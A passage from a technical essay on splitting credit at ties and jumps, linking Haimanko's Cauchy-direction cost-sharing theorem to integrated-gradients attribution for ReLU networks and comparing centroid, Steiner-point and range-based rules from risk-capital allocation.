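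At this point Haimanko cites a theorem of Samet and colleagues to cover all piecewise-linear costs with finitely many kinks on the diagonal, but that theorem excludes kinks with negative weights. One can avoid this gap by using their extension to polynomials, and then the argument with a neighbourhood of measure below 2ε.

The measure is spread evenly along the diagonal. Suppose the cost is the average of the n inputs capped at t₀, or min((x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, t₀). By consistency all goods have the same price, and by cost sharing that price is t₀/n. The slope in each good is 1/n before t₀ and 0 after it, so the part of the diagonal up to t₀ must have measure t₀.

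The axioms also require an even split whenever exactly two linear pieces meet along the path. Let F = min(c · x, d · x), where the weights in each of c and d are non-negative and add up to 1. Subtracting the part common to c and d leaves the minimum of two weighted sums that share no goods. Consistency and rescaling invariance let us treat each sum as a single good. These two goods are interchangeable, so each is charged half the cost. The price of good i is therefore (cᵢ + dᵢ)/2, the average of its two slopes. So any plane through the diagonal divides the directions into two halves of equal probability, which implies that opposite sets of directions have equal probability.

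### The proof: only Cauchy directions fit

How the rule treats ties among three or more pieces depends on the whole distribution of directions. To determine this distribution, Haimanko compares problems with different numbers of goods. Starting from a cost function with n goods, Haimanko replaces xᵢ with αxₙ₊₁ + (1 − α)xᵢ, a blend of good i and a new good. By consistency and rescaling invariance, the new good's price is α times the old price of good i.

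Blending the last two displacements in the distribution of directions for n + 1 goods must give the distribution for n goods. Haimanko proves this for almost every blending weight α between 0 and 1, and, when n is at least 3, for α = 0, where the cost ignores the new good. When α = 0, cost sharing rules out positive weight on moving the extra good alone. The argument also shows that the distribution is the same for every good and does not change when the goods are reordered.

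The final step is a lemma that Haimanko proves in the paper on markets. The measures describe only directions, so the size of a displacement is unknown, and so is any shift common to all goods. To remove both, the lemma uses the ratios

zᵢ = (yᵢ − y₄)/(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃) for i = 5, 6, …,

where y is the displacement and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to zero. Because the distributions for different numbers of goods fit together, these ratios form a single infinite sequence. Reordering the goods does not affect its distribution, so de Finetti's theorem applies to the ratios, as it does to the displacements in Mertens's proof.

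Blending also requires αz₅ + (1 − α)z₆ to have the same distribution as z₅ for every α from 0 to 1. Only constants and Cauchy variables satisfy this, and the links between the measures exclude constants. The Cauchy variables' centre m and scale σ both cancel in (zᵢ − z₅)/(z₆ − z₅), so the distribution of directions is the same for every rule that satisfies the axioms.

The same argument works on the part of the diagonal up to any t₀. The direction is therefore independent of the position, which gives the integral over t in the formula. For a piecewise-linear cost, the slope just off the diagonal changes only on finitely many planes of directions, and a Cauchy direction lies in one of them with probability zero. The formula therefore holds for the whole class. For convex costs, the proof needs non-decreasing marginal costs to scale only for this last continuity condition.

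### From costs to ReLU networks

Pure ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise-linear functions. Haimanko's second class therefore consists of the ReLU networks whose output is nondecreasing and zero at the origin. Removing both restrictions requires the same change of coordinates that Lundstrom and colleagues use for smooth functions.

For example, let F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 0). The ReLU receives zero along the whole path.

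1. Measure each input by its distance from the baseline: y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 1 − x₂. Both now rise from 0 to 1, and the function becomes f = ReLU(y₁ − y₂).
2. The slope of f in y₂ can be −1, so add y₂. The result is ReLU(y₁ − y₂) + y₂ = max(y₁, y₂), which never falls.
3. Haimanko's theorem gives max(y₁, y₂) the shares (1/2, 1/2).
4. Subtract the shares of the added term, (0, 1). The shares for F are (1/2, −1/2).

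The second step works for every pure ReLU network, because such a network has finitely many linear pieces and its slopes are therefore bounded. By additivity, the size of the added term does not affect the resulting shares. Inputs that do not change are held fixed and get a share of zero. Haimanko's appendix extends the rule to piecewise-linear functions that can decrease, so only the shift and the reflection are new here.

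For a general baseline, the result is

Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ E[slope of F in xᵢ just off x′ + t(x − x′) in the direction D] dt,

where Dᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)Xᵢ. If the path has no ties, this is integrated gradients. It depends only on the function, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ both give (1/2, 1/2). The program ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₂, which computes x₁ but for which software can give x₂ all the credit, now gives the correct shares (1, 0).

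The formula also resolves the other ties described earlier. In the image with two identical two-pixel patches, each of the four pixels gets 1/4. For the median of three equal inputs, the slope just off the path is 1 for whichever input has the middle displacement and 0 for the others. Each input therefore gets 1/3 instead of the 0 that integrated gradients gives.

The shares at a tie are less obvious when filters overlap. Suppose a row of four pixels brightens uniformly from 0 to 1, and the network takes the largest of the three averages (x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₂ + x₃)/2 and (x₃ + x₄)/2. The middle average is the largest when X₃ > X₁ and X₂ > X₄. These events are independent and each has probability 1/2, so the middle average is the largest with probability 1/4, and each outer average with probability 3/8. The pixels' shares are therefore (3/16, 5/16, 5/16, 3/16). Splitting the maximum evenly among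 the three averages would give (1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6), because an even split does not account for the pixels they have in common.

No machine-learning paper appears to have connected Haimanko's theorem with attribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list nine papers that characterise the Aumann-Shapley rule, but not Haimanko's. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, extend the rule to models with jumps, such as ensembles of decision trees, without citing Haimanko or Mertens. They describe neural networks as infinitely differentiable everywhere, although a network in their experiments has two ReLU layers. Between jumps, their formula integrates the ordinary gradient, so it gives no answer for max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1). Sarpong and Commey (2026) still state the Aumann-Shapley charge only for differentiable cost functions.

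### Networks with curved layers

Haimanko's theorem does not apply directly to a network that contains softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Softmax is curved, so the network is not piecewise linear. The same is true of networks that contain sigmoids or the smooth units in most large language models.

Suppose a rule satisfies the axioms on a larger class that contains both the piecewise-linear functions and some curved network F. The piecewise-linear functions already determine the measure, so if F's slopes are bounded and are continuous for almost every position and direction, the rule must give F the same average of slopes. This argument assumes that the rule covers F, and the path-method theorem for networks with kinks needs the same kind of assumption.

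A ReLU network with a softmax or sigmoid only at the end meets the condition on slopes. Near almost every point of the path, the ReLU part consists of a few linear pieces, and the final layer multiplies their slopes by a factor that varies continuously. For example, suppose the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is applied to z = max(x₁, x₂, (x₃ + x₄)/2). As the inputs go from 0 to 1, the output rises by about 0.231, from 0.5 to 0.731. The inputs split this increase in the same proportions at every point of the path, so the shares are the four-input shares multiplied by 0.231, or about (0.077, 0.077, 0.039, 0.039).

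When a network uses softmax internally, as in attention layers, later ReLUs can have curved kinks, so one would have to check the condition on slopes for that particular network.

### Is consistency reasonable for pixels and tokens?

Consistency compares functions with different numbers of inputs. This is natural in cost sharing, since an accountant can list red and blue cars separately or together. For images, the closest comparison is a change of resolution. Suppose a camera replaces one pixel with 100 smaller ones, and the network averages them and then computes as before. In a three-way tie, that part of the image would receive about 0.252 of the credit under normal directions instead of 0.333, while its credit would not change under Cauchy directions.

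However, an image model usually has a fixed number of inputs, and someone who explains only that model never has to make the comparison. If the number of inputs is fixed at four, normal directions satisfy cost sharing, additivity, rescaling invariance and monotonicity, and they treat all inputs alike. They also satisfy average cost for homogeneous goods, the weaker form of consistency that Sun and Sundararajan state. This axiom applies only to functions of the sum of all the inputs. That sum rises steadily along the path, so the path cannot stay in a kink. Sun and Sundararajan leave open whether the uniqueness results hold for attribution.

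Haimanko's proof cannot simply stop at a fixed number of inputs, because de Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence.

Part of the requirement still makes sense for a single model. If the model depends on x₃ and x₄ only through their sum, moving brightness from one to the other should leave the shares of the remaining pixels unchanged. For max(x₁, x₂, x₃ + x₄), x₁'s share under normal directions is about 0.348 at (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) but 0.338 at (1, 1, 0.9, 0.1). Under the Mertens mechanism, it is 1/3 at both points. This condition excludes normal directions, but Haimanko's theorem does not show that it singles out Cauchy directions when the number of inputs is fixed.

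The case for consistency is weaker for text. A language model distinguishes tokens by their position, so its output rarely depends on two tokens only through their sum. Text also has no equivalent of dividing an image into smaller pixels.

This choice of distribution matters only at some ties among three or more linear pieces. Where two pieces meet, any distribution of directions that is symmetric around zero gives the average of their gradients. The shares for the three overlapping windows are also the same for any continuous, independent and identically distributed Xᵢ.

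## What other rules split a tie, and which axiom does each give up?

Banks and insurers face the same problem when they divide risk capital, the money they must hold against losses, among their divisions. Suppose a firm has two divisions and holds enough capital for the worse of two scenarios. In one, each unit of division 1 loses 3 and each unit of division 2 loses 1. In the other, the losses are reversed. With x₁ and x₂ units, the firm needs capital of

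r(x₁, x₂) = max(3x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 3x₂).

At (1, 1), the firm loses 4 in both scenarios. Doubling both divisions doubles both losses, so the scenarios tie along the whole straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The candidate gradients, called subgradients for a convex function like r, are (3, 1), (1, 3) and all their weighted averages. Each gives two shares that add up to 4, and the axioms of the path-method theorem allow all of them.

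Such ties can result from minimising risk. If the firm has two units in total to divide between its divisions, then r = 2 + 2·max(x₁, x₂), which is lowest exactly when x₁ = x₂. Grechuk, Palczewski and Palczewski (2018) warn in *On the solution uniqueness in portfolio optimization and risk analysis* that minimising risk can force a portfolio onto a kink.

Ties also arise under expected shortfall, a common risk measure that averages the losses in the worst few per cent of cases. Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde (2019), in *A generalization of the Aumann-Shapley value for risk capital allocation problems*, give an example with three states of the world:

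| Probability | Loss of division 1 | Loss of division 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 45% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The worst 10 per cent of cases consist of the first state and another 5 per cent from the second or third state, which tie. The capital is 5 either way, but the shares are (1, 4) if the extra cases come from the second state and (2, 3) if they come from the third.

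### Choosing one worst case

Centrone and Rosazza Gianin (2018), in *Capital allocation à la Aumann–Shapley for non-differentiable risk measures*, let the user break ties. They study risk measures defined as the maximum, over several probability models, of the expected loss minus a penalty for the model. At each point on the straight path, the user picks a model that attains this maximum and charges each division its expected loss under that model. A division's share is its average charge along the path.

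Every choice gives shares that add up to the firm's capital, and a division's share is the sum of the shares of its parts. If all the penalties are zero, no division pays more than the capital it would need alone. With positive penalties, a division can pay more, but the excess is at most the average penalty along the path.

In Centrone and Rosazza Gianin's numerical example, one model gives the maximum on the first half of the path and two others tie on the second half. The firm's capital requirement is −1, so it could release 1. One of the tied models gives the two divisions shares of 1/6 and −7/6, and the other gives −1/4 and −3/4. The first division pays under one choice and receives a credit under the other. They leave open which choice is best.

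When only two gradients tie, the midpoint is an obvious compromise. It is (2, 2) in the opening example, (1.5, 3.5) for expected shortfall and (−1/24, −23/24) here. The centroid, the Steiner point and the Mertens mechanism all give these shares. They can disagree when three or more gradients tie, because the subgradients may then fill a polygon or a solid, and there are several ways to define its middle.

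### The centroid

The centroid is the centre of mass of the set of subgradients. It treats interchangeable inputs alike, and changing an input's units does not change its share. It also satisfies consistency. If x₃ and x₄ enter the function only through their sum, splitting the merged input in two copies its coordinate in every subgradient, and so copies its coordinate in the centroid. For max(x₁, x₂, (x₃ + x₄)/2) at (1, 1, 1, 1), the centroid gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6), as the Mertens mechanism does.

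But the centroid is not additive. Suppose a firm's capital is the sum of a charge for market risk, max(x₁, x₂, x₃), and a charge for fraud, max(x₁, x₂), and each division has one unit. The subgradients of the market charge form a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and centroid (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Those of the fraud charge form a segment with midpoint (1/2, 1/2, 0). Adding the two centroids would give division 3 a share of 1/3.

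The subgradients of the total are all the sums of a point in the triangle and a point on the segment. They form a trapezoid with corners (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). At height h, meaning where the third coordinate equals h, its width is proportional to 2 − h. The average height is

∫₀¹ h(2 − h) dh / ∫₀¹ (2 − h) dh = (2/3)/(3/2) = 4/9.

The centroid is therefore (7/9, 7/9, 4/9). The fraud charge does not depend on division 3, yet it raises what division 3 pays from 1/3 to 4/9. If the fraud charge is a times as large, division 3 pays (3a + 1)/(6a + 3), which approaches 1/2 as a grows.

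Adding a scenario that is almost the same as an existing one can also make the centroid jump. For max(x₁, x₂), the centroid gives x₁ a share of 1/2. If we add 0.99x₂ + 0.01x₃ to the maximum, the subgradients at (1, 1, 1) form a triangle with two corners close together, and x₁'s share drops to 1/3.

Grechuk's *The center of a convex set and capital allocation* (2015) proposed a rule of this general kind. It uses Lim's definition of the centre of a convex set, which also works in infinitely many dimensions. The shares of a division's parts add up to the division's share, and no division's share exceeds the capital it would need alone. In the opening example, the centre of the segment is (2, 2). Grechuk and colleagues later called the rule "centroid capital allocation" and noted that it lacked an axiomatic foundation.

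### The Steiner point

Grechuk and colleagues then looked for a way to define a gradient for every convex function at every point. They require four properties:

- **Additivity.** The extended gradient of a sum is the sum of the extended gradients.
- **Rotation invariance.** Rotating the coordinate system rotates the extended gradient with it.
- **Continuity.** If the one-sided slopes of a sequence of functions at a point converge in every direction to those of another function, the extended gradients converge too.
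- **Agreement on linear functions.** A linear function keeps its ordinary gradient.

By continuity, two functions with the same subgradients at a point must have the same extended gradient there. The problem is therefore to choose a point for every closed, bounded convex set. Schneider had solved it in 1971. In two or more dimensions, exactly one continuous choice respects sums of sets, rotations and shifts, and it is the Steiner point:

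S(K) = the average, over uniformly random directions X, of the point of K that lies farthest in direction X.

In a polygon, the farthest point is almost always a corner. Each corner's weight is the angle the boundary turns there, divided by 360°. In the trapezoid, the boundary turns 120° at (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and 60° at the other two corners. The weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the Steiner point is (5/6, 5/6, 1/3). This equals the sum of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2, 0), as additivity requires. In the thin triangle, x₁'s share is 0.499, close to the 1/2 it gets without the extra scenario.

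Grechuk and colleagues also prove that the extended gradient is the limit of the average ordinary gradient in a ball around the point as the ball shrinks. So if a firm measures its position with a small random error, the gradient it should expect to find is the Steiner point. The error can be uniform in the ball or normally distributed, because both make all directions equally likely.

Normal directions violate consistency. In the four-input maximum, they give x₃ and x₄ together about 0.304 instead of 1/3. By Schneider's theorem, only the Steiner point has the remaining properties, so no other choice of point can keep them and restore consistency. The Mertens mechanism is also additive and continuous, but it gives x₃ and x₄ together 1/3, so it must violate rotation invariance. Its random directions have Cauchy coordinates, and one coordinate is often much larger than the rest, so the direction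 points almost along one input's axis. Rotating the coordinates therefore changes which directions are likely.

| Rule | Share of x₃ in max(x₁, x₂, x₃) + max(x₁, x₂) | Combined share of x₃ and x₄ in max(x₁, x₂, (x₃ + x₄)/2) | Property it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 4/9 | 1/3 | Additivity |
| Steiner point | 1/3 | 0.304 | Consistency |
| Mertens mechanism | 1/3 | 1/3 | Rotation invariance |

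Rotation invariance seems the easiest axiom to give up when the inputs are separate things, such as two divisions or the brightness of two pixels. Rotating the axes by 45° replaces the two inputs with multiples of their sum and difference, which don't correspond to individual divisions or pixels. A rotation also requires all inputs to share a unit, whereas rescaling invariance lets each input have its own.

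Additivity is harder to give up for neural networks. A piecewise-linear network need not be convex, but it is always a difference of two convex piecewise-linear functions. One can apply an additive rule to each function and subtract the results, and the answer is the same whichever two functions one uses. The centroid rule's answer depends on that choice. For example, max(x₁, x₂, x₃) can be written as [max(x₁, x₂, x₃) + max(x₁, x₂)] − max(x₁, x₂), and subtracting centroids then gives x₃ a share of 4/9 instead of 1/3. One could instead take the centroid of the whole network's Clarke subdifferential, but that rule is not additive either.

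For some functions, the Steiner point and the Mertens mechanism must give the same result. In the example with market risk and fraud, the gradient just off the path depends only on the order of the three displacements. Normal and Cauchy directions both make all six orders equally likely, so both rules average over the orders, as the Shapley value does. *The Shapley value of TU games* (2012) proves more generally that in convex games, where a player adds more to larger coalitions, the Shapley value is the Steiner point of the core.

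### Splitting divisions and splitting scenarios

Boonen and colleagues get a form of the Steiner point by averaging over paths. They divide each division into n equal steps and add the steps one at a time, charging each division for the capital its own steps add. They average these charges over all orders and let n grow. With n = 1, the average is the Shapley value. For large n, a typical path is a distance of order 1/√n from the diagonal, which is much larger than a single step, 1/n. Almost every step therefore stays inside one linear piece. In the limit, the weight of each tied gradient is the fraction of directions perpendicular to the diagonal that lead into its piece, so the shares are the Steiner point of the set of subgradients.

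Boonen and colleagues also prove that, under their rule, adding a fixed amount to one division's loss adds that amount to its share, multiplying all losses by a positive number multiplies all shares by that number, and no share is negative if capital never falls as divisions grow. They do not give a set of axioms that only this rule satisfies.

In their main numerical example, three divisions face five scenarios, and the firm holds capital for the worst one. Four scenarios tie at a total loss of 1, with divisional losses of (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1). The rule gives these scenarios weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, so the divisions' shares are (1/2, 0, 1/2). The four points form a rhombus with its centre at these shares. The centroid and the Mertens mechanism also give the centre, so the example can't be used to distinguish the rules.

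Suppose a firm has three divisions, and each loses 1 in a different scenario and nothing in the others. Each division pays 1/3 of the capital. Because the rule violates consistency, a manager could cut a division's charge by about 9 per cent by splitting it in half on paper. Giving each half n/2 steps instead of n would restore the charge of 1/3, but the rule would then need a measure of each division's size as well as the capital function.

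Grechuk and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the Steiner point to scenarios instead of divisions. Their extended gradient attaches a weight to each scenario, and a division's share is the weighted sum of its losses. The weights depend only on the firm's total loss in each scenario, so splitting a division cannot change the other divisions' shares. *Extended gradient of convex function and capital allocation* (Grechuk, 2023) bases axioms for capital allocation on the same idea, for convex risk measures that double when every position doubles.

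The shares now depend on how the firm lists its scenarios. In the opening example, the two tied scenarios have equal weights, so the shares are (2, 2). Suppose an analyst divides the second scenario into two with identical losses for both divisions. The worst-case loss is still max(3x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 3x₂), but three scenarios now tie, and by symmetry each has a weight of 1/3. The shares become

(1/3)·(3, 1) + (2/3)·(1, 3) = (5/3, 7/3).

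A rule that uses only the capital function of the divisions, such as the Mertens mechanism, still gives (2, 2).

### Reporting the whole range

The remaining option is to report every possible way to split the tie. This gives up a single answer, but the full set has an economic meaning for the risk measures that Boonen and colleagues study. It is the fuzzy core, the set of all ways to split the capital so that no combination of whole or partial business units is charged more than it would need alone.

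The ends of the range are also useful for decisions. In the opening example, division 1's share can be anywhere from 1 to 3. A small expansion of the division raises the firm's capital by 3 per unit, while a small reduction lowers it by only 1 per unit. The compromise share of 2 matches neither change. In *RiskTrace*, Sui and Tang (2026) distinguish such sensitivities from accounting splits. For max(w₁, w₂) at (1, 1), they regard the equal split as an accounting convention that a firm should declare. Removing either position leaves the capital unchanged, so selling one would not save the firm the 1/2 assigned to it.

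A separate range for each input is not enough, because the shares depend on one another. In the opening example, either division can have a share of 3, but not both at once. A complete report must list the corners of the set, and there may be many. If expected shortfall averages the five largest losses and ten equally likely scenarios tie for those places, there are 252 ways to choose the five. Centrone and Rosazza Gianin, in *Capital Allocation for Set-Valued Risk Measures*, also develop allocation rules that return sets, but for risk measures whose own values are sets.

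For a neural network, the range can show which parts of a heat map are arbitrary, such as the split between two identical patches. But one must compute the range for the whole network, because adding the ranges of its parts can make it too wide. For |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| on the diagonal, adding the ranges of the two terms would give x₁ any share from −2 to 2, but its only possible share is 0 because the function is zero everywhere. This cannot happen when the terms are convex, because the subgradients of a sum are then exactly the sums of the terms' subgradients.

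## What happens when the function jumps?

When the function jumps, the shares don't add up to the total change in output, because part of that change happens at the jump, where there is no slope to integrate. Ties don't cause this problem, since any choice of slopes from the Clarke subdifferential gives shares that add up to the right total.

ReLU units and max pooling are continuous, so networks that combine them with smooth layers never jump. Jumps come from components that switch abruptly from one output to another:

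- **Decision trees** compare one input with a threshold at each branching and return a constant at the end of each branch. Random forests and boosted trees add up many such trees.
- **Hard thresholds** turn a score into a yes or no, for example when a lender approves every applicant above a cutoff.
- **Top-k routing** scores a network's specialised subnetworks and runs only the k with the highest scores. The output can jump when one subnetwork overtakes another at the cutoff.
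- **Quantization** rounds numbers to a small set of levels to save memory and computation.
- **JumpReLU units** return z if z reaches a positive threshold θ and 0 otherwise, so they jump by θ. Some sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, use them.

### The missing change

Let F be 1 if x₁ + 2x₂ is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). At the point (t, t) on the straight path, x₁ + 2x₂ equals 3t, so the output jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 1/3. The gradient is zero before and after the jump. Integrated gradients therefore gives (0, 0), although the output rises by 1.

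With a JumpReLU, integrated gradients misses only part of the change. If the unit receives z = x₁ + 2x₂ and its threshold is 1, its output rises from 0 to 3 on the same path. Its slopes in x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 2 after t = 1/3, so integrated gradients gives them shares of 2/3 and 4/3. These add up to 2 instead of 3 because they leave out the jump of 1 at the threshold. Evaluating more gradients along the path does not recover it.

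The proof that extended the path-method theorem to kinks bounded each share between the shares of smooth functions with smaller and larger slopes. Both bounds fail at a jump. A smooth function whose slope in x₁ never exceeds that of the step must have a slope of at most 0 everywhere, so the best lower bound is 0. The upper bound requires a smooth function that rises at least as much as the step whenever x₁ rises. No continuous function can do this, because it would have to rise by at least 1 between points on either side of the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, however close together they are.

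Positivity and completeness still require two non-negative shares that add up to 1, but the path-method axioms do not determine these shares. We can approximate the diagonal by a staircase that raises x₁ by 1/n, then x₂ by 1/n, and so on. Only one input moves at a time, so that input gets the change in output and no derivative is needed. If n is a multiple of 3, the staircase crosses the line while x₂ moves, so x₂ gets the full share of 1. If n is one more than a multiple of 3, x₁ gets it. As n grows through either sequence, the shares of every smooth function approach its integrated gradients. The two limits are therefore different rules that satisfy all four axioms on sums of smooth functions and multiples of this step.

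### Dividing a jump by the surface normal

The natural repair is to replace the jump with a steep ramp, so that the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x₁ + 2x₂ rises from 1 to 1 + 1/m. The gradient on the ramp is (m, 2m), and the ramp covers 1/(3m) of the path. The shares are therefore 1/3 and 2/3, however steep the ramp is.

For a jump of size J across a smooth surface, let w be a normal to the surface at the crossing, meaning a vector perpendicular to it. The same calculation gives input i

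J · wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − xⱼ′).

Adding these shares of the jump to the integrals of the slopes restores completeness. The JumpReLU's jump of 1 adds 1/3 and 2/3 to the earlier shares, raising them to 1 and 2.

We can get the same rule without smoothing the function by shifting the path instead. If we raise x₁ by a small ε all along the path, the output reaches 1 earlier by ε/3. If we raise x₂ instead, it reaches 1 earlier by 2ε/3. The average output along the path rises by these amounts, and dividing them by ε gives the shares, 1/3 and 2/3. This method averages the output first and then differentiates, which reverses the usual order. Neyman's survey describes Mertens's extension of the diagonal formula in the same way.

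Consistency and rescaling invariance also support this split. If we measure the second good in units half as large, its demand becomes 2 and the cost depends only on the sum of the two goods. By consistency, both goods then have the same price per unit. The three units cost 1 in total, so the shares are again 1/3 and 2/3.

Rounding a smooth function gives another check on the rule. For x₁x₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), integrated gradients gives shares of 1/3 and 2/3. If we round the output to the nearest tenth, it changes only in ten jumps of 0.1. Each jump happens on a level curve of x₁x₂², whose normal at (t, t) is the gradient (t², 2t²), so the rule divides every jump in the ratio 1 : 2. The rule therefore gives the rounded function the same shares as the original, while integrated gradients would give it (0, 0).

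With top-k routing, the jump occurs on the surface where two subnetworks have equal scores. The rule divides the jump among the inputs according to how strongly each one changes the difference between the scores. This part of the attribution does not depend on how the inputs affect the two subnetworks' own outputs.

The shares can become very large when the path crosses the surface at a shallow angle. Suppose that F is 1 if x₁ − 0.9x₂ is at least 0.05 and 0 otherwise. On the path to (1, 1), x₁ − 0.9x₂ rises only to 0.1, and the shares are 10 and −9 for a jump of 1. They are 10 and −9 because a fine staircase along this path crosses the line ten times upwards while x₁ moves and nine times downwards while x₂ moves. The slopes of the neighbouring pieces limit the shares at a kink, but there is no such limit at a jump.

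### Other smoothings and corners

The ramp gives the split (1/3, 2/3) because its contour lines are parallel to the surface. Other smooth functions can converge to the same step at every point and give a different split. With S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), let

Fₘ(x) = S(m(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + √m + a · arctan(m(x₁ − x₂))).

The arctangent stays bounded, so as m grows the first term decides the limit everywhere except on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. There, √m takes the limit to 1. The functions therefore converge to F at every point. On the diagonal the arctangent is zero, but its slopes are am and −am, so the gradient of Fₘ is proportional to (1 + a, 2 − a). The shares converge to

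(1 + a)/3 and (2 − a)/3.

For a = 0 this is the normal rule, for a = 1/2 the shares are equal, and for a = 2 the first input gets everything. If a is between −1 and 2, Fₘ never falls when an input rises, so positivity does not rule out these smoothings.

The alternative smoothings bend their contour lines exactly where the path crosses, which is hard to justify. At a flat surface, smoothing the output with a local weighted average leads to the normal rule whatever the weights, because the average depends only on the distance from the surface.

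The surface where a function jumps has no single normal at a corner. Let F be 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the corner at (1/2, 1/2). If the input is (1, 1.01) instead, x₂ reaches 1/2 first and F jumps when x₁ does, so x₁ gets all the credit. If the input is (1.01, 1), x₂ gets all the credit. The corner is therefore another tie, and every split (λ, 1 − λ) with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 is a weighted average of the neighbouring splits (1, 0) and (0, 1).

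The random directions of the Mertens value resolve corners the same way they resolve kinks, and their distribution can matter here too. Suppose the output is 1 only when x₁, x₂ and (x₃ + x₄)/2 all reach 1/2. The last condition to be met gets the credit, so the shares are the same as for max(x₁, x₂, (x₃ + x₄)/2), and normally distributed directions again violate consistency.

### Generalized Integrated Gradients

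Merrill and colleagues developed Generalized Integrated Gradients for loan underwriting in the United States, where lenders must explain model-based decisions. Lenders may combine trees with neural networks and convert the combined score into a percentile rank. The method follows the straight path, integrates the slopes between jumps and adds a term for each jump.

Every split in an ordinary decision tree tests one input, so its surface is perpendicular to that input's axis and that input is credited with the whole jump. For example, let F be 2x₁ if x₂ is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 1/2, which gives x₂ a share of 1. The output then rises by another 1 because of x₁, so the shares are (1, 1).

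When the path meets k splits at once, the method averages over every order in which the k inputs could cross their thresholds. In each order, an input gets the change in output at its own crossing, so the average is a Shapley value. This agrees with the random directions of the Mertens value, which make all orders equally likely.

Merrill and colleagues state that theirs is the only method satisfying their axioms, which include completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. The axioms also require that an input that does not change gets nothing, that reversing the path reverses the signs of the shares, and that changing the function away from the path does not affect the shares. The theorem covers only jumps across surfaces perpendicular to an axis. For other surfaces they suggest the normal rule, but they warn that different approximating functions lead to different splits.

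As worded, the axioms contradict one another. Symmetry requires equal shares whenever swapping two inputs leaves the function unchanged, even if the inputs change by different amounts. For the function x₁ + x₂, with inputs moving from (0, 0) to (1, 2), linearity, dummy and completeness give shares of (1, 2), while symmetry requires (1.5, 1.5). The contradiction disappears if symmetry applies only to inputs with equal baselines and equal final values.

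The corrected axioms still do not single out integrated gradients on smooth functions, because none of them is a positivity axiom. With two inputs that change by d₁ and d₂, we can add

d₁d₂(d₁ · ∂³F/∂x₁²∂x₂ − d₂ · ∂³F/∂x₁∂x₂²),

evaluated at the midpoint of the path, to the first share and subtract it from the second. All the axioms continue to hold.

The claim can be repaired for trees if every input rises, no jump falls on an endpoint, and we add invariance to changes of unit and zero point. Only the function near the path matters, so linearity lets us treat each crossing separately. Where the path crosses a single split, dummy and completeness give the whole jump to the input that is split on. At a corner, where the path crosses splits on several inputs at once, we rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, which makes all the thresholds equal. Any function around the corner is then a weighted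 sum of functions that equal 1 once all the inputs in some group have crossed their thresholds, and 0 otherwise. Symmetry divides the jump in each of these functions equally among the inputs in its group, and the weighted sum of these shares is the Shapley value.

Merrill and colleagues' experiments check mainly whether the results look reasonable:

- On a standard dataset of two interlocking half-moons, they added a third input and trained boosted trees. The third input got no credit when it was pure noise, some when it was half noise, and all of it when it was a copy of the answer.
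- On points drawn from two overlapping ovals, the method's shares formed three groups, one for each oval and one for the overlap. The shares from TreeExplainer, a Shapley-value method for trees, separated the groups less clearly.
- On forest-cover data, they applied the method to a tree ensemble, a neural network and four combinations of the two. The ranking of the inputs changed from model to model, and there was no correct answer to compare it with.

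They also report that only a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one split, so the corner rule seldom mattered. It would matter more for images with quantized pixels, because pixels with equal values that brighten together cross every level at the same time.

Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, describe a faster procedure for trees. It follows the path down each tree and divides the path wherever its two ends fall on different sides of a split. This produces an ordered list of the splits crossed and the output between them. Their version leaves out corners, where the path crosses several splits at once, because k simultaneous splits have 2ᵏ regions around them. They suggest sampling these regions.

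Ward and colleagues compare the method with the Shapley-Shubik rule, which can handle jumps because it assigns each change to whichever input is moving. For the step at x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, each input causes the jump if it moves first, so the rule gives shares of (1/2, 1/2), while the straight path gives (1/3, 2/3). Ward and colleagues prefer the straight path because paths that move one input at a time go further from the training data. In their experiments with missing data, such paths could give less consistent attributions. The choice of path makes no difference when the function is a sum of single-input functions, such as an ensemble of trees with one split each.

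*Feature Attribution from First Principles* starts by specifying the attributions for functions that are 1 inside a region and 0 outside, then uses linearity to derive attributions for other models, including decision trees and random forests. The user therefore decides at the outset how to divide a jump among the features.

### Fixed costs

A fixed cost is a jump at the baseline, because producing nothing costs nothing but producing any amount incurs the whole fixed cost. *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices* (Mirman, Samet and Tauman, 1983) shows that the axioms of the Aumann-Shapley theorem become inconsistent when extended to fixed costs. Suppose the cost is x₁ + x₂ + C, with one unit of each good. The consistency axiom requires equal prices, so each good's price is 1 + C/2. But we can also split the cost into x₁ and x₂ + C, and additivity then gives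 a price of 1 for the first good and 1 + C for the second.

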